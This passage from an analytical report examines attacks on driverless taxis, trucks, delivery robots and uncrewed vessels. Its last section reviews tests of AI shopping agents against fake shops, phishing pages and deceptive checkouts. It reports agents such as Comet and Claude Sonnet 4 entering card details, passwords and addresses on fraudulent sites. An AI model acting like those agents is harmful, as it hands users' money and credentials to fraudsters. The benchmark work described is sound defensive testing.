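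*Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) quotes a video in which the group behind the campaign told people to place the cone gently and make sure the car was empty. The second instruction suggests that these activists, at least, saw a difference between stopping a machine and stopping a person. If the car had had a driver, they would have been holding up somebody at work, and the driver would have got out and removed the cone. Coning probably depends more directly on the driver's absence than any other attack on driverless taxis.

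Neither company answered questions about why a cone stopped its cars. Ziwen Wan, who helped find flaws in needlessly cautious planning software, told the broadcaster NPR that excessive caution might be the cause, but had not studied either company's software. Stopping would also be reasonable when an unexpected object covers part of a car's view, whether or not someone put it there deliberately.

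Cruise told Taylor that the pranks had little impact on its fleet but that obstructing its cars risked creating congestion. The first claim is plausible, because Safe Street Rebel had carried out dozens of conings over a few months, or at most one or two a night. Waymo had about 100 cars on the streets at any given time, and Cruise had 100 by day and 300 at night. A larger group could have caused much more disruption, since a cone costs almost nothing and the company has to send someone to each stopped car. Waymo called the protest vandalism and said it would call the police on people who interfered with its cars.

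City officials worried more about the cars than the cones. The police and fire departments counted 55 times in six months that self-driving cars had obstructed rescue operations, for instance by running over fire hoses or blocking firehouse driveways. Coning attracted a lot of publicity, but in August the regulator approved the expansion by three votes to one. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then made Cruise halve its fleet because one of its cars had collided with a fire engine, not because of coning.

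Stern's list of pranks also includes ordering a dozen or more driverless taxis to the same address, which Stern predicted rather than reported as an incident. A human driver who found ten other taxis waiting outside one house would suspect a hoax and could tell the dispatcher. Software can be programmed to notice this too, but only if somebody thinks of it beforehand.

### Crowds and fires

On the evening of 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded a Waymo car, broke its windows and set off fireworks inside, which burned out the car. Fortune (2024) cites a fire department estimate that about ten people took part. Waymo confirmed in Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco* that the car was empty.

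Onlookers cheered. Elffers expects people to behave better when others are present, but that depends on the others disapproving of bad behavior. When the crowd enjoys the spectacle, S can turn negative, as it may for a teenager whose friends are watching him steal from an unstaffed shop. The number of people on the street is therefore not a reliable measure of how well they protect a car.

Crowds in Los Angeles damaged at least six Waymos in June 2025, during protests against federal immigration raids. They set some on fire, destroying them. Mathews (2025), in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*, reports that all riders had got out before the attacks and that nobody from the company was hurt. Waymo then withdrew its cars from the city centre but kept serving the rest of the region.

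Mathews doubted whether the protesters had singled out driverless cars. They also burned electric scooters and vandalised dumpsters, and the police showed video of people looting a shop, so the Waymos may have been attacked only because they were nearby. If so, the lack of a driver mattered more for the opportunity than for the motive. Most taxi drivers would avoid a riot or leave when it reached them, partly out of fear for themselves. A driverless car depends on its software or someone at the company to decide that a street has become dangerous.

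The cost per attack was also far higher than in most other cases. Analysts put the price of each car at $150,000 to $200,000, so six destroyed cars would cost $900,000 to $1.2 million, although not all of the damaged cars were a total loss.

### The Denver eggings

Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026, covering 60 square miles with what The Colorado Sun describes as "dozens" of cars. One man boxes the cars in with his own car and traffic cones, throws eggs at them from his seat or on foot, and then drives away.

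Stumpf attributes the figure of about 30 attacks to a police report, but according to the account quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), it is Waymo's own count, and a company investigator reported only seven of the attacks to the police. The police report, filed in October, links those seven to the same man. He may well have carried out the others too, since the method is distinctive, but the police evidence for that seems thinner. If Waymo had not disclosed the others, Denver's records would show only about a quarter of the attacks.

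The investigator told the police that Waymo's cameras had recorded the incidents, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… God's work*. The police had also traced the man's car to a leasing company, but he had still not been publicly identified in late November. Even with a picture of a face and a number plate, someone still has to find out who was driving that day.

Prosecutors objected that there was no damage, and so no crime, and treated the dispute as a civil matter. Their objection would still apply if the man confessed to the police.

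Stumpf puts Waymo's cleaning cost at up to $2,000, and Tangermann reports a total of roughly $2,000 for the incidents. If that total covers all 30 eggings, it comes to about $67 each, plus the fares the cars would have earned while out of service. Waymo's spokesman called vandalism unacceptable and said the company would support whatever steps the police thought appropriate.

The case shows why the q in the net-gain formula is best split into parts:

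q = P(identified) × P(charged, if identified) × P(punished, if charged)

Cameras raise the first factor, but if prosecutors see no crime, the second factor is zero and so is q, however good the pictures are. A civil claim could still lead to a penalty, but someone would have to identify the man and decide that a $2,000 cleaning bill was worth suing over.

Repeated attacks should normally raise an offender's chance of being punished at least once. If each attack carries a 5 per cent chance of punishment, the chance of getting through 30 unpunished is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. This offender has done so. One man's record is weak evidence, but he now has good reason to believe that q, his own chance of punishment per attack, is well below 5 per cent.

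In other cases too, identifying an attacker did not guarantee punishment. Barmann reports that San Francisco police arrested a 45-year-old man in the summer of 2025 after four documented attacks on Waymos.

| Case | What the police had | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Revolver, Chandler, 2018 | The suspect | Arrest |
| Jeep, Chandler, 2018 | The suspect | Warning |
| Man standing in the road, Chandler, 2018 | The suspect | Warning, and an offer to send the vans elsewhere |
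| Four attacks, San Francisco, 2025 | The suspect | Charge of felony vandalism |
| About 30 eggings, Denver, 2026 | Video and a car, but no name | No charge |

When the police had a suspect, the consequences ranged from a warning to a felony charge. They seem to have depended on how serious the harm or threat was and on whether somebody wanted to pursue the case. Five cases from three cities with different laws are far too few to estimate how much each factor mattered.

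### Riders inside stopped cars

Most of the attacks so far involved cars that were empty or had only an employee aboard. When a rider is inside, an attacker who stops the car also traps a member of the public. Some attackers are angry at the car and turn on the paying rider. Others are targeting the rider and exploit the car's cautious driving to reach them.

Doug Fulop's experience is an example of the first kind. In January 2026, he and two others were riding through San Francisco at night when a man crossed in front of the car, came back and started screaming at them. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) reports that the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. The car stayed still because he was close to it. Getting out seemed more dangerous than staying, since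 he was also trying to open the locked doors.

The passengers called the emergency number and Waymo's support line. Support staff stayed on the phone but said they would not direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. Riders cannot drive the car themselves. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the attacker on, which distracted him. He moved away, and the car drove off. Police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supports Fulop's account, but The Star mentions no arrest or charge.

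*Incident 1599* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, reports that two men stopped Sherman Watson's Waymo at a junction in San Francisco's Marina District on 9 May 2026. One grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed where it was while they climbed on it and smashed its windows. Watson, who was in the front passenger seat behind the shattering windscreen, asked remote support to move the car, but they declined. Barmann reports that Watson could not sound the horn either. The attack lasted about ten minutes. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass, feared that the men would kill him and later sought therapy.

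The police classified the attack as "malicious mischief", which describes the damage to the car better than the danger to Watson. He asked Waymo for the video, but the company refused because it saw no proper legal justification. Barmann adds that the police could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. The investigation therefore depended on Waymo, whose loss was some broken glass, even though Watson was the person in danger. A taxi driver would have been a second witness and would have had his own reasons to want the men caught.

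Men have also stopped driverless taxis to harass the women inside. In 2024, Amina Green was alone in a Waymo in San Francisco when two men stood in front of it and refused to move, leaving the car idling. KQED reports that the encounter lasted a few minutes, that the car displayed a message saying help would come shortly, and that Waymo staff contacted her several times during and after the encounter. Green later wrote that she had felt like "a sitting duck". In another video from that year, three women scream as vandals spray-paint their taxi.

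Green's harassers needed only a car that would wait for as long as they stood there, whether or not they had a grievance against robots. The game models show why such a car gives them no reason to leave. They could have done the same to a human taxi driver, but without being sure how he would respond.

These attacks lasted from a few minutes to about ten, much longer than the crimes of under a minute that Elffers describes. The victims could not leave, and the attackers seem to have felt no urgency. Although a longer attack should in theory be riskier for the attacker because the police have more time to arrive, a patrol that takes seven minutes would still have missed Fulop's attacker, and Watson would have waited seven minutes for it while glass was being broken.

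Remote support was available in all three cases and gave the riders company, reassurance and contact with the police, but it could not frighten the attackers or get the riders away. In a story about a passenger stuck in a Waymo while a man outside pulled a knife, Gazetteer SF asked the self-driving safety researcher Philip Koopman whether remote staff could do more. He doubted it, because a random operator would probably not understand the situation in time. He thought a trained team of crisis specialists with full control of the car might do better, but he did not think the industry was ready to say who would be responsible if they hit someone.

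### The case for staying put

There is a reasonable case for Waymo's refusal to drive away from Fulop's attacker, as the Star says a taxi driver would have done. A car weighs about two tonnes, and a man holding its bumper or leaning on its hood can fall under it. Support staff are seeing him for the first time, through cameras, and have to decide within seconds whether he is dangerous, drunk or asking for help. If a company instructed its staff to drive at people, running someone over would be the result of a policy rather than one driver's panicked mistake, and Camara and Fox's argument about premeditation in programmed collisions would apply as well.

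Judged only by the physical injuries so far, staying put is also the lesser harm, even when it means six frightening minutes behind locked doors. Nobody in the cases above suffered worse than Watson's possible cut, whereas driving off might have broken an attacker's legs or killed him.

A driverless car can protect a rider from robbery in a way that a nervous driver might not. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, says five men on electric bicycles surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles in May 2025, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after about five minutes. According to The Star, he felt safe inside, and the cameras recording the men reassured him. He thought a human driver might have panicked, made the confrontation worse or made him hand over his wallet.

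Green reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Although she saw a driver as some protection, she still felt safer in a Waymo than with a ride-hailing service, because drivers had watched videos at the wheel or otherwise made her uncomfortable.

The policy's weak point is that it depends on attackers giving up before they break into the car. Fulop thought the man would eventually have broken a window if he had kept hitting the same one. The men who attacked Watson did break the windows, and only their own choices kept them from doing worse. Locked doors also don't protect passengers from guns or fire. The Chinatown car and the Los Angeles cars were empty when they burned, but if someone had been inside, the advice to stay in the car would have been dangerous.

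Waymo's reasons justify refusing to drive at a person, but they don't explain why Watson could do nothing at all. If the attacker is in front of the car and the street behind is clear, reversing endangers him much less than driving forward. Sounding the horn endangers nobody, and late at night in the Marina District it might have brought someone to a window.

Riders who lose confidence may also end up less safe. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy. Waymo's data show 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the cities it serves. If these figures apply to the trips Fulop would have taken, switching to a human driver would spare him a small risk of being trapped but raise his risk of a serious crash. That may still be a reasonable choice for someone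 who finds a deliberate attack much worse than an accident.

### Attacks per mile, and attacks on taxi drivers

In 2024, Waymo called incidents like Green's "exceedingly rare" and pointed to about 100,000 rides a week in three metropolitan areas. In 2025, it provided 15 million trips. If attackers had trapped 150 riders that year, many more than the handful of published cases, that would be one trip in 100,000. So the risk to an individual rider is probably small, unless the published cases are a tiny fraction of the real number.

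The figures behind the incident reports allow only rough attack rates, so it is unclear whether driverless taxis attract more attacks than ordinary ones. Waymo's vans drove more than 25,000 miles a day in Arizona at the end of 2018. At that pace, they would have covered about 18 million miles in two years, and 21 attacks would come to 1.2 per million miles. The true rate was probably higher, because the fleet was presumably smaller at first and the mileage covers the whole state, while the attacks were in Chandler.

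For Denver, the calculation needs guesses about the fleet. Suppose Waymo ran 50 cars there, each covering 1,000 miles a week, for 12 weeks:

30 ÷ (50 × 1,000 × 12) = 50 attacks per million miles

That is about 40 times the Chandler figure. But the Denver rate mostly reflects one man's repeated attacks in a city with a small fleet, so the comparison doesn't show that removing the safety driver made attacks 40 times as common. The Chandler rate has the same problem to a lesser degree. If the police counted each of the six attacks with the Jeep separately, one household accounted for more than a quarter of the total. The cities, years and kinds of attack also differ.

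Reporting distorts the rates in both directions. Waymo reported only seven of 30 eggings in Denver and, by its own account, a handful of incidents in Arizona. In Los Angeles, the police did not know whether anyone had filed a report on the burned cars. But a driverless taxi records everything around it, and a rider with a phone can make a frightening incident national news, whereas a human taxi driver whose car is egged usually doesn't report it.

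A fair comparison also has to include violence against taxi drivers, whom people rob, beat and sometimes kill, because this can't happen in a car without a driver. Records from London's buses suggest how much this may matter, since conductors suffered far more than their share of the assaults. Like the conductors, taxi drivers deal directly with strangers over fares, and they often do so alone and at night.

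Let D be the harm that attackers do to drivers per million trips. Let P be the harm to passengers from attacks, including attacks by drivers, and V the damage to vehicles. The subscripts h and a stand for human-driven and automated taxis. Removing the driver reduces the total harm from attacks if

D > (Pₐ − Pₕ) + (Vₐ − Vₕ)

The incident reports provide scattered examples of Pₐ and Vₐ but nothing on the other three terms, apart from remarks such as Green's about her drivers. A proper estimate would need all five terms for the same city and the same hours, because a taxi in central San Francisco at night encounters different people from one taking commuters to the airport.

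The terms also need a common scale, and a count of incidents is a bad one. The 30 eggings in Denver cost about $2,000 to clean up, whereas one burned car in Los Angeles cost at least $150,000. The harm to Watson during his ten minutes is much harder to measure in dollars, because his physical injury was slight and the police classification reflects little more than the damage to the car.

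## Theft from driverless trucks, delivery robots and uncrewed vessels

A driverless taxi carries little that a thief could sell, but a truck may carry copper, computer hardware or twenty tonnes of beer. Driverless trucks have been hauling freight in Texas only since May 2025, so there is little evidence on how thieves treat them. Much more is known about thefts from ordinary trucks, including when the driver hinders the thief, makes no difference or even helps.

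### How thieves steal cargo

Much cargo is stolen while nobody is with it. *The Fight Against Cargo Theft* (Short and Murray, 2025), a study for the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), uses the term straight theft for taking a whole load, often with the trailer, from places such as truck stops and rail yards. In pilferage, thieves open an unattended trailer and take part of the load, and the carrier may not find out until delivery.

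Hijackers take the load from the driver by force. *Cargo theft has a new playbook* (Abbott, 2026) describes one version, in which a driver stops for a disabled vehicle blocking the road, opens the door to investigate and meets two armed men.

Other thieves use deception, which the industry calls strategic theft. In a fictitious pickup, they pose as the carrier due to collect the load. In double brokering, they take on the job under false pretences and hire an honest carrier to drive the goods to a different address. *$1.7M condom heist exposes growing cyber-enabled cargo theft risks* (Shchedrina, 2026) describes a shipment of condoms and lubricants that never reached Walmart.

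The United States has no federal count of these crimes. Heavy Duty Trucking's *New Trojan Driver Cargo Theft Scam Bypasses Carrier Vetting Systems* calls CargoNet the most comprehensive substitute. CargoNet is part of the insurance data company Verisk and collects reports from the United States and Canada. The totals below come from Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026), and the approximate losses are calculated from the percentage increases in those sources.

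| Period | Incidents | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,607 | about $450 million |
| 2025 | 3,594 | $725 million |
| January–September 2025 | 2,755 | about $520 million |
| January–September 2026 | 2,072 | $719 million |

Thieves are stealing less often but taking more valuable loads. Where CargoNet knew the value of the stolen goods, the average rose from $261,115 in the first nine months of 2025 to $448,456 in the same months of 2026.

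Deception accounted for 2.2 per cent of thefts in CargoNet's data in 2018 and 25 per cent in 2023, according to Short and Murray. Heavy Duty Trucking reports 1,839 such incidents in 2025, just over half of the total. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) lists 158 fictitious pickups among 677 incidents, and 378 that it classifies simply as theft. Fictitious pickups are only one form of deception, so these shares are hard to compare.

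FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026) says fictitious pickups rose from 18 per cent of incidents in the third quarter of 2025 to 25 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Total incidents fell by a third to 547 over the same period, so the number of fictitious pickups fell from roughly 147 to 137, although Claims Journal describes them as on the rise.

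CargoNet misses many thefts because reporting is voluntary, and carriers apparently fear that it will raise their insurance premiums (FreightWaves, *Fear of high premiums keeps cargo theft underreported*). ATRI surveyed 95 carriers with nearly 90,000 trucks and estimated that theft cost trucking $18 million a day in 2023, or about $6.6 billion over the year (CCJ, *Cargo theft costs trucking $18 million per day, most loads never recovered*). CargoNet's figure for 2023 was $332 million, a twentieth of that. The survey may overestimate losses, since carriers that have lost cargo probably have more reason to answer.

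The security company Overhaul found that thefts at US truck stops nearly tripled in the third quarter of 2026 (Guthrie, 2026), while CargoNet's total fell by a third. Both figures could be right, because CargoNet's total covers every kind of location, not just truck stops. But Overhaul sells protection against cargo theft, and the number of thefts could have been small to begin with.

### The driver as guard, target and accomplice

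A driver can guard a load only while he is near it. CCJ reports that carriers in ATRI's survey located 24.3 per cent of thefts at their own terminals, where the driver has often gone home. Another 19.4 per cent happened at overnight parking places and 16.9 per cent at rest stops or truck stops, where the driver may be asleep in the cab. The risk of waking him probably deters some thieves, but the survey covers only thefts that took place, so it doesn't measure how many thieves left an occupied truck alone.

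Hijackers target the driver because he controls the truck. Overdrive's *Another large fleet makes autonomous move* describes the hijacking of a Home Depot truck whose stolen goods ended up in a storage unit in New Jersey. One of the victims freed himself and called the emergency number. The defendants face up to 30 years in prison.

Penalties can still be severe when no victim is present. Short and Murray cite a Georgia law that punishes cargo theft of more than $1 million with 10 to 30 years in prison, whether or not the thief threatens anybody. F in the net-gain formula can therefore stay high for valuable freight even without a driver, unlike in the Denver eggings.

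Drivers can also be accomplices. Heavy Duty Trucking describes a method in which a gang member gets a job with a reputable carrier and works normally until the carrier gives him a valuable load. He parks where the gang has told him to and walks away for a break. The carrier fires him for carelessness, and he applies to another. The Transported Asset Protection Association, an industry body, says it has seen this several times. It suggests that drivers should work for a carrier for six months to a year before they carry the loads thieves most want.

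A driver's ability to doubt a suspicious request often doesn't prevent theft by deception. In a fictitious pickup, the driver is one of the thieves. In double brokering, according to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the driver works for an honest carrier that does not know it is helping criminals. That driver may still notice warning signs. In Short and Murray's study, a broker advises carriers never to check in at a warehouse under another company's name, and to distrust a same-day job that pays $1,000 for 150 miles. A driver who refuses such a job may prevent a theft that the shipper has failed to detect.

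### Driverless trucks on the road

Aurora Innovation began hauling freight in Texas without anyone at the wheel in May 2025, but the cabs were not always empty. Axios' *With a load of pastries, Aurora hits driverless truck milestone in Texas* (2025) describes an executive riding in the back seat, and OECD's *Aurora Advances Autonomous Trucking Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) records that Aurora put a human observer in its trucks later that month. Heavy Duty Trucking's *The Major Autonomous News No One is Talking About* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the company had ten driverless routes and was making 1,000-mile runs without a human driver.

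No theft from a truck running without a driver appears to have become public. The closest case is from September 2026, when thieves took two trailers overnight from PlusAI, a self-driving truck company in Fremont, California. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, reports that one trailer carried the logo of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each held about 20,000 pounds of sand, which PlusAI uses to simulate freight in tests. The thieves broke in, found the sand and left the trailers nearby. PlusAI said it had never before lost a tractor or trailer in its ten years.

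According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Ellopták a PlusAI önvezető tesztpótkocsijait* (2026), the stolen trailers were parked outside with manual locks, while PlusAI's self-driving tractors were indoors. An ordinary trucking company's trailers would have been just as exposed. Automation may have played a part only if the logo led the thieves to expect computer chips, which is a guess.

The lack of recorded thefts is weak evidence that driverless trucks are safe, because there have been so few of them. CCJ gives a rate of one incident a year for every 75.8 trucks. Suppose that 20 driverless trucks had operated for all of the 19 months since May 2025. At the ordinary rate, they would have had 0.42 incidents on average:

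20 ÷ 75.8 × 19/12 = 0.42

The chance of no incident would be e^−0.42, or about 66 per cent. Driverless trucks could have the same risk as other trucks, or twice the risk, without anyone having seen a theft yet.

Verisk expects organised thieves to keep specialising in metals and business computer equipment. Rogelberg cites Overhaul's finding that thefts of AI-related equipment have risen by 34 per cent since 2024. Neither vendor's claim compares trucks with and without drivers.

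Driverless trucks should suffer less theft on the road. American rules let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours before taking 10 hours off. A 1,000-mile trip at an average of 60 miles an hour takes nearly 17 hours, so a driver working alone has to park the load overnight. A driverless truck doesn't need to, though it may still stop for fuel or inspections. It also has no driver for a gang to threaten, bribe or plant. Some new trucks have no cab, so thieves could not simply climb in and drive one away. Knuttson (2026), in *Cab-less trucks face a real-world freight test in Ohio*, reports on plans by Einride and EASE Logistics to test such trucks on local roads.

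Terminals may become riskier, however. If a driverless truck covers only the motorway and human drivers do the local stretches, the trailer has to wait at each end for a driver to collect it. Carriers already report more thefts from their own terminals than from either overnight parking or truck stops. If a company shortens the journey by ten hours but then leaves the trailer in a yard for six, it could lose much of the security benefit.

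Thieves might also stop the truck on the road, as people have stopped driverless taxis. Abbott's hijackers also rely on drivers stopping for blocked roads, but they then have to threaten the driver. Thieves who stop a driverless truck don't need a weapon and can go straight to the trailer doors. They would still have to unload heavy goods or hitch the trailer to their own tractor while cameras recorded them and the company called for help. They might have enough time to do this on a remote road.

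A driver who walks round the truck at a stop may notice a broken seal or a door that isn't quite shut. A driverless truck loses that check, but it also has no driver who could tamper with the load. The Senate testimony describes thieves changing the number of items, the weight and the seal number on the shipping papers, so that the recipient signs for a short load without noticing. Such theft can go undetected for months even when trucks have drivers.

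Changed instructions are probably a more serious risk. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) warns that criminals are breaking into the computer systems of brokers and carriers to impersonate them and redirect deliveries. A holiday analysis by Verisk explains that changing the address after pickup gets round checks that only verify that the carrier is genuine. A human driver sent to a self-storage facility instead of a supermarket warehouse might ring the office, but a driverless truck follows the new instruction unless the software flags it or somebody at the company questions it. Driverless trucks can currently use only a small number of approved routes, which offers some protection because criminals can't send them to just any address, but that protection will weaken as the network grows.

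### Expected loss on one trip

ATRI's survey allows an estimate of what these changes might be worth. CCJ reports an average loss of $383.60 per truck per year. If a truck makes 100 trips of 1,000 miles each year, the expected loss is $3.84 per trip. If the average theft also costs the same everywhere, each location's share of thefts is its share of that loss. The driverless truck makes no overnight or rest stops, and in the last column the risk at terminals doubles because trailers wait there longer.

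| Place of theft | With driver | Without driver | Without driver, terminal risk doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier's own terminals | $0.93 | $0.93 | $1.86 |
| Overnight parking, rest and truck stops | $1.39 | $0 | $0 |
| Elsewhere | $1.51 | $1.51 | $1.51 |
| Total (rounded separately) | $3.84 | $2.44 | $3.38 |

Removing the driver saves $1.39 per trip if nothing else changes, but only 46 cents if the terminals become twice as risky. Neither estimate includes new thefts from trucks that someone has deliberately stopped. If each of these cost $273,990, CargoNet's average for 2025, one in about 197,000 trips would cancel the larger saving:

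$1.39 ÷ $273,990 ≈ 1/197,000

A theft on one in about 595,000 trips would cancel the smaller saving, so even a very rare new attack could make driverless trucks the more expensive option if thieves usually took the whole load. If they took only $29,108 worth of goods, the average loss in ATRI's survey, the attack would have to happen once in about 21,000 trips to cancel the larger saving.

The table also leaves out harm to drivers. If hijackers seriously harmed one driver per million trips, and preventing each case were worth $500,000, this would add 50 cents to the cost of every trip with a driver. Both numbers are invented, but 50 cents is more than the saving in the last column.

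For an ordinary load, none of these amounts is likely to decide whether a company automates, because a driver's pay for 1,000 miles comes to hundreds of dollars. They matter more for a trailer full of computer servers, which thieves target. An average over all freight is a poor guide to the risk to such a load.

### Delivery robots

A sidewalk delivery robot carries much less valuable cargo, usually a meal or some groceries, but it travels at walking pace and anyone can attack it. There seems to be no public data for calculating the rate of theft or damage per delivery, and no published figure for operators' losses. Videos show people kicking robots, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

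In 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that the delivery company Serve Robotics had given Los Angeles police video of an attempt to steal one of its robots, and that the case ended in two convictions. The target was the robot itself, which is worth far more than the food it carries. The cameras led to punishment in this case, unlike those on the Waymos in Denver.

Even a low theft rate would be hard to interpret, because some robots that look unattended have people with them. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours following delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. They found human operators following the robots too, in casual clothes and face masks, with controllers to steer them when something went wrong. When a customer came to collect an order, the operators hid in nearby buildings and came out only if the customer had trouble. One operator said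 they finished at five in the afternoon.

A hidden operator can step in during a theft but does little to deter thieves who don't know the operator is there. People who see the robots every day may know, and may be deterred. Even if these trials had few thefts, the same robots might not be safe without an operator at midnight.

Cheon and Shin also observed pedestrians routinely giving way to the robots. Passers-by called them cute, while people who regularly shared the street with them found them admirable. The trials had been running for at least 18 months, so this was not just a response to novelty. In France and Greece, by contrast, people learned to push in front of automated minibuses. One possible reason for the difference is that a small robot is hardly in anyone's way, so people gain little by pushing in front of it.

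Damage to robots probably matters more to an operator than stolen food. Suppose, again with invented prices, that a robot saves $4 per delivery compared with a courier, and that a stolen meal costs $30 to replace. The company could lose one meal in eight and still spend less than it would on couriers. If a robot is worth $5,000, losing one to vandals every 1,250 deliveries would cancel the saving.

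Attackers may want something other than food. *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems* (2024) lists changing the destination, replacing the item with a harmful one and preventing the delivery as possible goals of attacks on robots that work inside buildings. It does not report incidents. Replacing an item is harder when a courier is holding the bag.

### Uncrewed aircraft and vessels

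Armed forces have another reason to care whether anyone is aboard: killing a crew may provoke retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling used this idea in *Arms and Influence* (1966) to explain the small American garrison in West Berlin. The soldiers could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but their deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. People who can't resist an attack can therefore still raise F in the net-gain formula.

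Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz on 20 June 2019. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, and Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets, then called them off. He said a general had told him that the strikes would kill about 150 people, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He had also told reporters that it would have made a big difference if somebody had been aboard the drone. An Iranian commander said Iran had chosen not to shoot down an American plane that was flying nearby with about 35 people aboard.

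If both accounts are true, the absence of a crew made the drone a more acceptable target and also made retaliation harder to justify. But leaders don't always give their real reasons, and Trump may have wanted to avoid a war anyway. The restraint was also not complete, since American newspapers reported a cyberattack on Iranian military systems. War games by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg provide more systematic evidence. The national security professionals who played them responded less aggressively to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

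Iran seized three small, unarmed American sea drones in 2022 and later released them. In late August, an Iranian ship took one in tow in the Persian Gulf. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians let the drone go after about four hours. Days later, an Iranian warship picked up two more in the Red Sea and released them the next day, after American destroyers had arrived. The Navy said the cameras on those two drones were missing. Because the drones had no one aboard to protect them, crewed ships had to intervene.

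Iran had been willing to seize crewed vessels too. In January 2016, it captured two American patrol boats and their ten sailors, held them overnight and released them after negotiations. The United States did not retaliate with force then either. Capturing a crew may provoke a stronger response, but it also gives the captor hostages, which makes an armed response more dangerous.

Pirates who hold crews for ransom need people aboard. Oskar Levander, who worked on autonomous ships at Rolls-Royce, argued in 2017 that an uncrewed ship would be a much less attractive target. Designers could make it hard to board and lock its controls, and a navy could retake it without endangering hostages. The argument is convincing for kidnapping but weaker where pirates can demand a ransom for the ship or its cargo.

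It also barely covers ordinary theft at sea. In its review of cargo crime, BSI, the British standards body, describes piracy as booming in Asia. Many people who board ships in the Singapore Strait are after engine parts or scrap metal, and they often flee when the crew notices them. An uncrewed ship would need another way to drive them off.

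## Simulated scams against agents that shop

Fraudsters already run fake shops for human customers. Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* describes one network that has processed more than a million orders across 75,000 web domains since 2021. A purchasing agent looking for the same goods can end up in the same shops, so fraudsters may not have to change anything to take its money. Researchers have built imitation shops and markets to test how often agents would pay.

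### From the request to the payment

A purchasing agent combines a language model with a program that operates a browser. When someone asks for a spring coat, the program sends the model the request and the current page, usually as a screenshot or a list of its text and buttons. The model outputs one action, such as clicking a link or filling in a box. The program carries out the action and sends back the next page, repeating the cycle until the model marks the task as finished. The agent searches for coats, visits shops, compares products, fills a basket, enters the buyer's address and card details, and pays.

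A careful person might hesitate at several points. The web address may look wrong. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) describes a calculator listed for sale at a driving school's web address, which led to a shop whose domain was about 12 days old. The price may be too low, or the checkout total may be higher than the sum of the item prices. A form may include a field for information no clothes shop needs, such as a Social Security number.

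People often fail to hesitate when they encounter a scam. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that online fraud cost its victims $442 billion in one year, with shopping scams the most common type. It also shows a 2026 case in which Google's top sponsored result led to a fake Aldi shop selling a television that the real supermarket did not stock. An agent could therefore make mistakes and still be safer than its user, but agents may also be more likely to buy. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a study of 31,865 real shopping sessions in which language models, when predicting the shoppers' next actions, tended to predict more purchases than the shoppers made.

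### Ordinary scams

An agent can fall for an ordinary scam, one that would also fool a careless person, or it can obey instructions planted for it (prompt injection). Most of the tests with fake shops use ordinary scams.

In August 2025, the security firm Guardio tested Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent. In one test described in Guardio's *Scamlexity*, researchers told Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart site. In some runs, Comet refused or asked the user to complete the checkout. In others, it entered the saved address and card details and placed the order. Comet also followed a link in a fake bank email to a real phishing page, then helped the user fill in the login form. Guardio sells protection against scams, tested only one browser, and does not say how many runs it made. Its tests are good evidence that an agent can pay a fake shop, but they don't show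 how often this would happen.

*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes SCAM, a larger test built by 1Password, which makes a password manager. The test puts a model in 30 workplace situations with simulated email, web pages and passwords, each with a danger hidden in an ordinary request. Eight models went through all 30 situations three times, and their average safety scores ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In one situation, an email advertised a vacuum cleaner at 80 per cent off and linked to a lookalike of the manufacturer's address. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted the user's card number and home address, then congratulated the user on the timing.

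Even Opus 4.6 typed a password into a fake login page, and only then warned that the address was false. It could evidently recognise the scam but did not check before acting. Meller and colleagues then gave the models about 1,200 words of general security advice, such as checking a web address before opening it. Every model's score rose to at least 94 per cent, and critical failures, such as leaked passwords, fell from 287 to 10 over all runs. The announcement also gives totals of 65 and 2, with no explanation of the difference. 1Password wrote both the situations and the advice, so the advice may work less well against other dangers. Meller gives no figure for how often the advice made models refuse harmless requests.

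A dishonest shop can also overcharge customers for goods they want. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, altered the pages of a test shop while agents built on five models from 2024 and 2025 were using it. Sometimes the total at the checkout was 20 per cent too high, and sometimes the basket contained an item the agent had not chosen. When given only a general warning that websites might not be trustworthy, every agent that reached the wrong total or the extra item accepted it every time.

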